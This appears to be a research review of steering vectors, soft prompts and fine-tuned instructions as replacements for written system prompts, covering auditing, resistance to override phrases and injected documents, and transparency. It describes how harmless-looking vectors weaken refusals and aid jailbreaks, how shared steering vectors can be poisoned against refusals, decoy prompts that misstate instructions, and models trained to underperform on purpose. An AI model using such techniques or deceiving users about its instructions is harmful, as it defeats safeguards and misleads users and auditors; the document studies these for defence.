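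Facts are even harder to recover. When Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned on biographies of invented people, the oracles got about 14% of the facts right on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

Oracles can give an investigator a useful lead. One AuditBench model's responses are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with an oracle. It did just as well with prefills written by a helper model, finding the behaviour in 15 runs.

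In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training questions by asking about what a model will write next, which is hard to answer from the text so far. Together with activations from several layers and other changes, this raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still describe the gain in capability as marginal, but say the answers became substantially more specific and usable.

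### From one planted behaviour to a list of rules

A production prompt contains dozens of rules, whereas nearly all these test models have one planted behaviour. The main exception is an open copy of Marks and colleagues' model, which learned 52 habits that the reward model was supposed to favour. Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter and asked the model 100 general questions. Its answers revealed 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the aim that connected them. If the method worked equally well on a company's rules, an investigator would recover about a third of them and could not tell how many were missing.

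Adapters from outside the laboratory are also harder to read. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 adapters from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. They trained models to report whether each adapter had made them safer, riskier or neither in areas such as fraud and cyberattacks. On new adapters and areas, their best method was right 56.3% of the time with Qwen3 and 51.9% with Gemma 3. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. These safety changes were often accidental side effects, which may be harder for a model to report than an instruction the operator trained in on purpose.

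Whether an investigator can recover a conditional rule seems to depend on the condition. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. When a tool made it write users' messages, it invented users who mentioned working there, and the investigating agent then found the rule in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model was trained. The arbitrary code that Goel and colleagues used as a condition was never recovered. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in cipher. Their adapter revealed the missing refusals in seven of the models at least once, but never the use of a cipher.

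A shop's refund policy contains both kinds of condition. Sampling might reveal "unless the item is faulty", because customers bring up faulty items. "Within 30 days" depends on an arbitrary number, and the closest thing these studies tested was the secret code.

An investigator probably can't recover an instruction's exact wording in most cases. In Goel and colleagues' news test, each model learned from 100 stories based on one headline, without seeing the headline. The adapter's reconstructions scored 4.22 out of 5 for similarity on Qwen3 and 4.56 on Gemma 3, which indicates that it recovered the meaning. A student model in context distillation also never sees the source prompt, so its weights may not determine the prompt's wording at all.

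### Instructions that were never there

AuditBench can count a run as successful even if nine of the agent's ten guesses are wrong, so its success rates can hide many wrong guesses. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an agent would report a planted behaviour in a model without one.

Other results suggest that false reports are common. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter often describes behaviours from its own training set, especially when they attach it to the original model. They also applied it to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. These models reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, but AuditBench models that don't underperform reported it in 15.8%. An AuditBench steering tool meant to make models more honest led them to report faults they didn't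 have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Activation oracles usually give an answer even when they have little evidence for it. Bauer and colleagues reduced errors by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the secret-word test, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases. An investigator could use this to confirm a few rules with some confidence, but not to compile a complete list.

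Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims made by another kind of model that describes activations. They also found that longer training eventually made the model worse at some auditing tasks, including ones it had improved at early on.

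## Do these methods resist injected instructions better than text?

An attacker can override an instruction without reading it. A user who writes "ignore the above and answer normally" may stop a bot from talking like a pirate without knowing it was instructed to. Replacing the text prompt with vectors may hide the instruction, but a user could still override it by contradicting it.

Knowing the prompt helps an attacker, but in the ExtraHerO tests, injected commands often worked even when the reconstructed prompt was almost entirely wrong. Keeping the prompt secret does not prevent those attacks.

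It also matters whether the attack is a direct override by the user or comes from a document that an honest user gives the model. Researchers have mostly tested steering vectors against attacks by users, and soft prompts and fine-tuning against attacks in documents, so the methods are hard to compare.

### Why a vector can outlast "ignore the above"

Models learn in training that later text can change or cancel earlier text, as when a user asks for a recipe and then adds that it should be vegetarian. "Ignore the above" exploits the same ability, but it doesn't refer to a steering vector, because the vector isn't part of the text. The software adds the vector whatever the user writes, and if it does so at every position, the vector influences every token of the reply.

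The user's words still affect the outcome, because they change the activation h, and the later layers work on the sum h + αv. As a simplified example, suppose a reply can begin only with "Arr" or "The", and let x be the score of "Arr" minus the score of "The". Then

P("Arr") = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose a model is choosing between "Arr" and a plain English word, and x is the score of "Arr" minus the score of the other word. With no instruction, x is 0 and each word has a probability of 50%. A pirate vector that adds 3 to x raises "Arr" to 95%. If the user's request for plain English subtracts 2, "Arr" is still at 73%. If a more forceful message subtracts 5 instead, "Arr" falls to 12%, even though the vector is as strong as before. Real layers don't simply add the two effects, so the user's text can also change how much the vector affects the output.

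In one example, Wu and colleagues used a steering vector to stop a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from writing in capitals, while the user asked for an all-capitals guide to wrapping presents. The reply showed both influences, as the model introduced a guide "using all capital letters" but wrote it with ordinary capitalization.

A soft prompt has less of this advantage. Like a written prompt, it occupies positions in the input, so the model can attend to it less when later text contradicts it. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the models obeyed a written instruction that followed a soft prompt, although the two didn't conflict. A fine-tuned instruction, by contrast, occupies no position and acts on every token. Liu and colleagues had trouble overriding trained-in rules with a prompt, which suggests that an attacker might struggle too.

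### Steering vectors against users who contradict them

Wu and colleagues tested whether users could override 20 rules about the form of a reply, such as not to use emojis or include telephone numbers. For each rule, they trained a vector to produce the forbidden feature, then applied it with a negative strength to steer the model away from that feature. The user's message demanded the feature and told the model to disregard instructions against it. Programs checked whether the reply contained the feature, and a judge model scored the reply's relevance and fluency. The overall score, from 0 to 2, combines these three results using AxBench's method.

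For comparison, they wrote each rule as a prompt and placed it before or after the user's message. They also tested the 20 rules on requests that asked for the feature but didn't tell the model to disregard anything. The table shows the scores for the two larger models.

| Method | Gemma 3 12B, plain request | Gemma 3 12B, override | Gemma 3 27B, plain request | Gemma 3 27B, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
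| Written rule before the message | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| Written rule after the message | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

On the 27-billion-parameter model, the override wording lowered the vector's score by about a quarter. It lowered the written rule's score by 64% when the rule came first and by 83% when it came last. The vector already scored 0.19 higher than the rule placed first on plain requests, and this lead grew to 0.46 with the override wording, so only part of the final gap comes from better resistance to overrides.

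The gap was small on the smallest model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which scored 0.774 with the written rule first and 0.808 with the vector. Wu and colleagues explain that larger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. When they used a later layer, the vector did worse than the rule placed first. It scored 0.557 on the 2-billion-parameter model, which was much worse than the rule, and 0.518 on the 9-billion-parameter model, which was slightly worse.

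When Wu and colleagues tested broad subjects instead of rules about form, with no override wording, written prompts scored higher than vectors on all four models. On the largest model, the prompt scored 1.258 and the vector 1.031. Results also varied among the 20 rules about form. Vectors worked well for some, such as those about emojis or the language of the reply, but poorly for others, such as those about the past tense or line breaks. An operator therefore can't assume that a vector will enforce a given rule, even without an attack.

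In another test, Wu and colleagues filled the user's message with up to 200 sample exchanges that broke the rule, to get the model to continue the pattern. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the vector did much better than a written rule placed first, but only about as well as one placed last. Because the input was long, they applied the vector only to the last 100 tokens before the reply and to the reply itself.

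Placing the rule last worked worst in the override test, perhaps because the attacker's text included an instruction to disregard what followed. In the test with many examples, a written rule worked better when placed last, probably because it was then close to the reply. But this was also the set-up in which Gemma 3 often repeated its prompt, so a prompt can control the model without staying secret.

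### Resistance depends on strength

Bao and colleagues ran a similar test in the other direction, using vectors that steered the model to mention a concept while the user's request told it not to. For example, the operator wanted references to night-time, and the user asked for places to visit in November with no mention of night-time. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. PrOSV is their vector that acts on only four positions of the prompt. The last column shows how each method affects accuracy on school mathematics, which was 97.0% without steering.

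| Method | Steering score, ordinary request | Steering score, user forbids the concept | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.060 | 0.125 | 93.4% |
| PrOSV | 1.102 | 0.775 | 79.2% |
| Vector at every position | 0.982 | 0.925 | 6.9% |
| Same vector, 80% strength | – | 0.716 | 25.9% |
| Same vector, 50% strength | – | 0.141 | 77.6% |

The written prompt nearly stopped working when the user contradicted it, while the vector applied at every position lost very little. (The attack scores average 50 concepts and the ordinary ones 100, so the drops are approximate.) However, the strength that made this vector resistant also ruined the model's arithmetic. At half strength, the model recovered most of its arithmetic ability, but the vector resisted little better than text. PrOSV offers a better compromise, with about the same accuracy as the half-strength vector and more than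 five times its score under attack. The pattern was similar on two smaller Gemma models, though PrOSV resisted less well there, scoring 0.457 and 0.601.

The user in this test may be someone planning a trip who doesn't want to read about nightlife, rather than an attacker. The operator can specify in a written prompt which rules a user may change, but a constant vector opposes a reasonable preference as strongly as it opposes an attack. Such a vector therefore suits a rule that no user should change, such as a ban on legal advice, much better than it suits a default tone.

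Both studies also used attacks that were fixed in advance and not tailored to the particular vector. Defences against injected documents have done much worse when attackers could tailor their messages to the defence.

### When a harmless vector weakens refusals

Operators also rely on instructions they never wrote. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a constant vector can interfere with that training.

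Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, made two vectors with harmless aims. One made models more willing to answer ordinary questions, and the other made them reply in JSON, a structured data format. They tested the steered models on 400 harmful requests. The first vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, while reducing refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%. The JSON vector raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

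Steering also made jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, more likely to succeed. An automated jailbreak method succeeded on 77% of requests to the unsteered Llama 2, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. With the compliance vector, the success rates of two other methods rose from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%, though these were tested on only 50 requests. The attackers couldn't see or change the vectors.

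Xiong and colleagues trace the problem to the start of the reply. Models tend to signal a refusal in their first few words, such as "Sorry, I can't", and then continue consistently with that opening. They found that the steered and unsteered models' probabilities differed most in the first few tokens. A vector that favours a helpful opening, or the opening bracket of a data file, makes an apology less likely, and the model then tends to keep complying.

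They also describe the effect geometrically. Suppose a model refuses when its activation h has a high enough score in some direction w. Steering changes the score to

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If w is (−0.6, 0.8) and a harmful request gives the activation (1, 2), their dot product, the score, is 1.0, and a model that refuses above 0.5 will refuse. The pirate vector from the earlier example, (3, 1), was not designed to affect safety, but its dot product with w is −1.0, so it points partly away from refusal. Adding it at α = 1 lowers the score to 0, and the model answers the request.

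*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It used two simple jailbreak templates and vectors for a range of traits, made by subtracting average activations. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The effect didn't always match the trait's name. Vectors for flattery and openness generally made attacks easier, but one for coordinating with other AI systems made them harder.

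The angle between a vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the results better than the trait's meaning did. For one of the templates, the angle accounted for at least 85% of the variation in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest. The effect was strongest in the largest model. However, one vector that pointed towards refusal made models refuse many more harmless requests.

If the overlap causes the problem, an operator could subtract it:

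v⊥ = v − (v · r)r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If r is the w from the example, the pirate vector becomes (2.4, 1.8), and adding it leaves the refusal score unchanged. In the real models, this correction reduced the effect on attacks by only 11% to 25% on average. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction and that later layers can reintroduce what the correction removed.

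An ordinary safety test may not reveal that steering has made a model easier to jailbreak. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless questions that only sound dangerous. They used five methods and included harmful requests in the training data to preserve proper refusals. The models mostly stayed as safe as before on plain harmful requests, but nearly every combination of model and method became less safe when the requests came with jailbreak text. With jailbreak text, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's safety score (1 is best) fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36.

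They found that harmful requests with jailbreak text produce activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer harmful ones that contain jailbreak text. One of the five methods removes the overlap with refusal, much like Li and colleagues' correction, but it still lost 0.25 on that Llama model.

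Another of Goyal and Daumé's experiments is closer to prompt injection. They steered models to rely more on the text they were given than on what they had learned in training, which an operator might want for a bot that answers from company documents. The steered models used relevant documents more faithfully, but irrelevant or misleading text also distracted them more easily. That text contained wrong information instead of commands, so the experiment doesn't test injection directly.

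All three studies used fairly small open models, some from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current commercial systems. But none of the vectors was meant to weaken refusals, and their developers could easily have missed the effect. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. In a preliminary test, they also reduced the harm by including dangerous requests in the data used to make the vector.

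### Soft prompts that guard against injected documents

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained a soft prompt to make a model ignore instructions in documents. The operator's actual instruction stays in the input as text, so this protects control and not secrecy. They put five learned vectors, about 20,000 numbers in all, before the rest of the input and trained them with

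loss = −log P(y | t, x)

where t is the five vectors, x is the input and y is the reply the undefended model gives when the document is clean. Half of the 51,000 training inputs were clean, and the other half had an instruction inserted in the document. To lower the loss, the vectors must make the model answer as though that instruction weren't there. Training took an hour on four graphics processors.

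They compared these vectors with two written defences, a reminder not to follow commands in the document and a repeat of the user's task after it. They also tested two fine-tuning methods, StruQ and SecAlign. As *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, StruQ uses reserved marker tokens to separate instructions from data and trains the model to ignore commands on the data side. A filter removes the markers from incoming text so that an attacker can't fake them. SecAlign also trains the model to prefer the reply to the user's instruction over the reply to the injected one.

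The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Handwritten attacks use fixed wording. In optimised attacks, the attacker knows the defensive vectors and uses an algorithm to search for text that works against the particular model and its defence. In the agent test, the attacker tries to make the model call a harmful tool.

| Defence | Handwritten attacks | Optimised attacks | Agent test |
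|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 95.2 | 26.6 |
| Written reminder | 58.5 | 97.9 | 33.3 |
| Task repeated after the document | 68.4 | 99.8 | 12.8 |
| Five soft vectors | 1.7 | 48.8 | 5.2 |
| SecAlign, LoRA adapter | 0.6 | 37.4 | 2.0 |
| StruQ, LoRA adapter | 0.7 | 38.4 | 1.5 |
| StruQ, all weights | 0.0 | 28.8 | 0.6 |

The soft vectors resisted injected instructions far better than written warnings did, and against handwritten attacks they did nearly as well as fine-tuning. They had almost no effect on the average quality of ordinary answers. Like Li and Liang, Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage over text to the fact that vectors aren't limited to the embeddings of actual tokens. The trained vectors were about a hundred times as large as ordinary embeddings.

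Five vectors can't learn everything that fine-tuning can. When Chen and colleagues trained them with SecAlign's objective, the vectors blocked every handwritten attack on Llama 3.1 but noticeably reduced the quality of its answers. Results also differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Optimised attacks on the soft vectors succeeded 24.6% of the time on Llama 3.1 and 73.6% on Qwen2.5. The vectors aren't designed to defend against malicious users, so these results don't show whether they resist users' direct attempts to override instructions.

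### Defences against attackers who adapt

Even the best fine-tuned defence in the table let through more than a quarter of the optimised attacks, and fine-tuned defences have done worse in other tests. *SecAlign* (2024) reported that optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against its method as against StruQ. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested both methods on more varied tasks and found that an existing optimised attack scored above 0.80 against StruQ on both of its benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one, where 1 would mean that every attack worked. Versions of the attack adapted to the defences succeeded more often.

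Operating on vectors instead of words does not by itself make a defence safe from an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works or can observe how it responds, and keeps revising the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used several adaptive techniques against twelve published defences, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts their success rate above 90%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attackers evaded detectors that look for injections in a model's activations.

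Attackers can adapt to a defence without access to the model's weights. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), they only observed the model's behaviour and rewrote the injected text. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the best attack on each defence succeeded an average of 21.7% of the time with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adapted ones. The test used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the increase is more informative than the rates.

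Checks outside the model can stop attacks that the model itself fails to resist. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test used planted secrets, which code can recognise more easily than a broken rule about tone or advice.

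### The methods compared

The table shows the three replacements alongside a written prompt. A dash means none of these studies tested that combination. The entries show where each method has evidence in its favour, but they can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different models and tests.

| Method | Direct override by a user | Injected documents | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
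| Written prompt | Weak on larger models (0.774 to 0.275 on Gemma 3 27B) | Written warnings stop few attacks | Small loss of accuracy; may leak when placed last |
| Soft prompt | – | Strong against fixed attacks, but about half of optimised ones succeed; tested only as a guard for written instructions | Little change in answer quality; effect on refusals – |
| Steering vector | Stronger than text (0.960 to 0.734 on the same model), but only against fixed attacks | – | Can damage accuracy and weaken refusals |
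| Fine-tuned instruction | – (trained-in rules did persist when a prompt changed them) | Strongest against fixed attacks, but optimised ones often succeed; tested only as a guard for written instructions | Can weaken refusals; rules are hard to change |

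## What is lost when nobody can read the instructions?

An operator who keeps a system prompt private usually wants to hide it from users and competitors. The operator's own staff can still open the file, and an auditor can ask to see it. Replacing the text with vectors or trained weights can unintentionally hide the instructions from staff and auditors too. The table shows who can read the instructions in each form.

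| Arrangement | Users | Auditors | Operator's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompt | Can read it | Can read it | Can read it |
| Private text prompt | Can often extract at least part of it | Can read it if the operator allows | Can read it |
| Vectors or weights, source prompt kept | Can only question the model and watch it | Can read the source prompt if the operator allows, but have to test whether the model follows it | Can read the source prompt, but have to test whether the model follows it |
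| Vectors or weights, no source prompt | Can only question the model and watch it | Have to infer the instructions | Have to infer the instructions |

Keeping the source prompt on file is of limited help, because the model no longer receives it as input. If training failed to transfer a rule, or if someone changed the vectors later, the file would be wrong and nobody could tell by reading it.

### What people have done with readable prompts

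The best-documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In February 2025, users reading Grok's public system prompt noticed a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, an xAI cofounder said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out. A steering vector with the same effect would have been much harder to notice, since users would have seen only that certain sources were missing.

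Making instructions readable allows people to review them but doesn't ensure that they do. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change (VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement). The company already had a review process, but whoever made the change had got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

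The July incident was the most serious. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described complaints about a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Around the same time, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI searched for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system and checking whether the problem went away, and identified three lines in the prompt. These included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

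Ablation is harder without text. An operator can remove one vector from a soft prompt, but a single vector doesn't correspond to a single rule. Steering vectors would be easier to test if each rule had its own, since the operator could switch them off in turn. With a fine-tuned instruction, the operator might have to retrain the model without some of the examples. Even if ablation showed which vector was responsible for a problem, staff would still have to work out what was wrong with it, whereas anyone can see why a written instruction to match the tone of a hateful post is a bad idea.

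The July case also shows that a published prompt is useful evidence only if it's the one the model received. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who had been following the changes, first blamed two lines in the published prompt. xAI later identified different lines, which had never appeared in the published versions. Willison suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, instead of relying on staff to do it.

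Old prompts also let outsiders rerun a model with earlier instructions and compare its answers. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface, using system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July 2025, the prompt changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

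This is good evidence that a few lines of a prompt can introduce political bias, because the reporters could change the instructions while keeping the questions the same. But the test covered only one company's model and a small set of questions, and the reporters' account of Grok's history depends on xAI having published the right prompts. They needed only ordinary access, since the interface accepts any text as a system prompt. To repeat the test with old soft prompts or steering vectors, they would have needed the vectors themselves and either the model's weights or an interface that accepts vectors.

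Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat service in an archive that goes back to July 2024. In April 2026, Willison had Claude turn the archive into a series of dated files, so that software could highlight every change, and then wrote up the differences between the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Subtracting one version of a soft prompt from another would only give thousands of small numbers.

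Some instructions are almost impossible to spot from replies alone. *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) reported one. A user who asks a chatbot about a messaging app and hears nothing about privacy complaints has no reason to suspect an instruction, since the model might just have left them out. Someone who already suspected such a rule could test for it by asking about privacy, but reading the instruction is far easier.

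### When a company announced hidden steering

In June 2026, Anthropic planned to use some of these methods on its own customers without telling them when. Its new model, Claude Fable 5, passed requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model and told the user. But when users asked for help building frontier language models, the safeguards would not be visible, according to the system card (Anthropic's safety document for the model), quoted by Willison (2026). They would make the model less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (the last of which includes LoRA).

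*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected because a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and never know it, although Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics included people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Within about a day, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguards visible. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restriction.

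The critics mainly objected to the silence and to limiting AI research at all. They would have had the same complaint if Anthropic had used only hidden text. They were able to object because of a plain-English description in a paragraph of a 319-page document. A company can therefore disclose a steering vector's purpose without publishing any numbers. But readers have to trust that description and can't check whether the vector does more than the company intended.

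A silent safeguard's mistakes are also harder to correct. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that users had helped Anthropic improve earlier filters by reporting harmless requests that the filters had blocked. If users can't see that a safeguard has affected their request, they can't report the mistake. The safeguard could also spread to more subjects without outsiders knowing. They might see that the model had got worse at something, but they wouldn't know whether the company had done it on purpose.

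Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a related problem. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, commits Claude to helping users as well as it can or making clear where it isn't doing so. Silent steering could break that commitment without any change to the document, because it acts when the model runs, not when it's trained. Forethought argues that companies should take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as their published specifications.

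### Decoys and false answers

When a model refuses to reveal its instructions, the user at least learns that it has some. ProxyPrompt's decoy makes the model misstate them. The decoy in the main experiments, "Stop stealing the prompts!", would fool few people. But Zhuang and colleagues also trained the model to report its instructions as "You are a GPT that refuses to answer all user queries", which is false but looks like a real system prompt. An operator could just as easily choose a bland sentence about being a helpful assistant, which most users would believe.

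In an image-generator test by Zhuang and colleagues, the hidden prompt included a made-up company's commercial strategy. If a real assistant were instructed to favour a brand, users would have good reason to ask about it, and a decoy would give them a false answer. Zhuang and colleagues warn that operators could misuse ProxyPrompt to hide harmful behaviour from oversight, and encourage responsible use and transparency.

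Using vectors to hide a chatbot's instructions also hides them from people with a right to know. The method works because it doesn't need to distinguish an attacker's question from an innocent one, so a regulator who questions the chatbot gets the same false answer as a thief. An operator could also mislead an auditor who inspects the vectors by training a soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell out a harmless instruction.

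But a decoy doesn't have to be false, because the training objective works with any target sentence. An operator could use "I have private instructions that I can't share". This would probably protect the prompt's wording about as well as a false sentence, though nobody seems to have compared the two. It reveals that a prompt exists, but most attackers assume that anyway. An operator who chooses a false sentence gains little extra secrecy and deceives honest users who ask.

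### Poisoned steering vectors

When a steering vector comes from someone else, even the operator may not know what it is meant to do. People already share vectors for popular open models on Hugging Face, and llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, can load one with a single command-line option. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a vector can do its advertised job and also weaken the model's refusals.

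In one scenario, an attacker shares a steering vector together with the texts used to make it and a recommended strength. The vector is the difference between two averages, computed from 20 pairs of texts. The texts in each pair are identical except that one also asks for the advertised behaviour, such as replying in Spanish. The attacker leaves that request alone but changes a few words elsewhere, for example "write" to "describe" or "poem" to "poetry". Each change shifts the average slightly, and an algorithm picks changes that turn the vector towards the anti-refusal direction, which makes the model less likely to refuse.

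Suppose activations have two numbers and the anti-refusal direction is r = (0.6, −0.8), the opposite of the refusal direction in the earlier example. An honest vector for Spanish might be (4, 3). Its dot product with r is zero, so it has no effect on refusals. After the word changes, the vector becomes

(4, 3) + 3 · (0.6, −0.8) = (5.8, 0.6)

The new vector pushes towards Spanish exactly as much as before, but it also lowers the refusal score by 3. Its length rises only from 5 to about 5.8, so checking its length wouldn't reveal the change. Its cosine with r is 0.51. In the real experiments, changing about 120 words across the 40 texts raised the cosine from between −0.10 and 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.59.

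Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested four behaviours (Spanish, French, lower case and bold text) on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With the poisoned vectors, the models answered 20% to 55% of harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with honest vectors at the same strength. On harmless requests, the poisoned vectors worked about as well as the honest ones, and sometimes slightly better. The exception was lower case on Gemma, where even the honest vector produced the behaviour only 14% of the time, so a careful user would have rejected it.

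A cautious user might make three checks before using such a vector, and the attack can pass all of them:

- Recalculating the vector from the texts gives the same numbers, because the problem is in the texts.
- The texts look normal. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened 960 poisoned texts for signs of harm or tampering, it flagged only 17.
- The vector does what it should on harmless requests.

The researchers therefore recommend testing shared vectors on harmful requests as well. A user can also subtract the part of the vector that points along r, which removed about 82% of the increase in harmful answers on average and barely affected the advertised behaviour. A similar correction did much less in Li and colleagues' tests of ordinary vectors, probably because those vectors weakened refusals in several ways, whereas this attack relies on a single direction. When the attacker had to keep the cosine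 below 0.10 to avoid detection, the attack on Llama's lower-case vector kept only 3% of its effect. But these defences work because the user knows what to look for. An attacker who wanted the model to recommend a certain product would use a different direction, and the study didn't test other goals.

A dishonest supplier can also hide a harmful instruction in a long text prompt, but the instruction still has to appear in the text. A reviewer who reads "answer in Spanish and never refuse a request" will spot the problem, but couldn't find it by reading the few thousand numbers in the corresponding vector.

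### What disclosure rules cover

The main federal rule in the United States, a 2025 executive order, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies must write this into contracts. They must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report problems, and a summary document about the model, system or data, but they don't have to ask every vendor for system prompts.

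An agency may ask for more if it thinks it needs to. The memorandum's examples include system-level prompts that give the model "natural language instructions" about how to respond. A soft prompt or steering vector contains no natural language, so a vendor could argue that this item doesn't cover it. A broader item lets the agency ask a vendor that didn't develop the model about any additional controls that modify its output, such as system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. This item doesn't name steering vectors, but they clearly modify the output. For a vendor that steers its own model, the closest item covers actions during training that affect how factual the answers are. That would include many fine-tuned instructions, but might not include a vector added when the model runs.

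The lists are only examples, so an agency could ask about vectors by name. It would probably get a description rather than the vectors themselves, because under the memorandum, agencies should avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. A LoRA adapter consists of weights, and a vendor could argue that a steering vector is also sensitive technical data. Without access to the adapter or vector, the agency can't test it independently.

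The order's neutrality rule covers more than its disclosure items. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output by any method, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A partisan instruction in a published prompt might be acceptable because users can read it, but the same instruction in a steering vector would break the rule unless the developer disclosed it in some other way. Proving a breach requires showing what the vector does and that the developer intended it.

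Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory guidance for its contracting officers in May. The memorandum expires after two years unless the Office renews it, and it doesn't apply to national security systems. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, criticises the memorandum for giving vendors too much choice over what to provide, letting them evaluate their own performance and being too lenient on existing contracts.

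Some parts of the European Union's AI Act depend less on instructions being text. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must document the system's general logic and main design choices and show the documents to the authorities on request. A steering vector that controls the system's behaviour seems to count as a design choice. But the public can't see these documents, and most chatbots aren't high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the system prompt to the EU's AI Office. Read literally, that covers only text, and it doesn't apply to a shop that builds an assistant on somebody else's model.

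### Reasons for hiding instructions

Operators have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A good prompt can take a lot of work to write, and a competitor who sees it can copy it in seconds. Zhuang and colleagues describe carefully chosen examples as valuable intellectual property. In one of their tests, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 11%. Some rules, such as the one allowing detailed answers in an educational context, also stop working once people know them.

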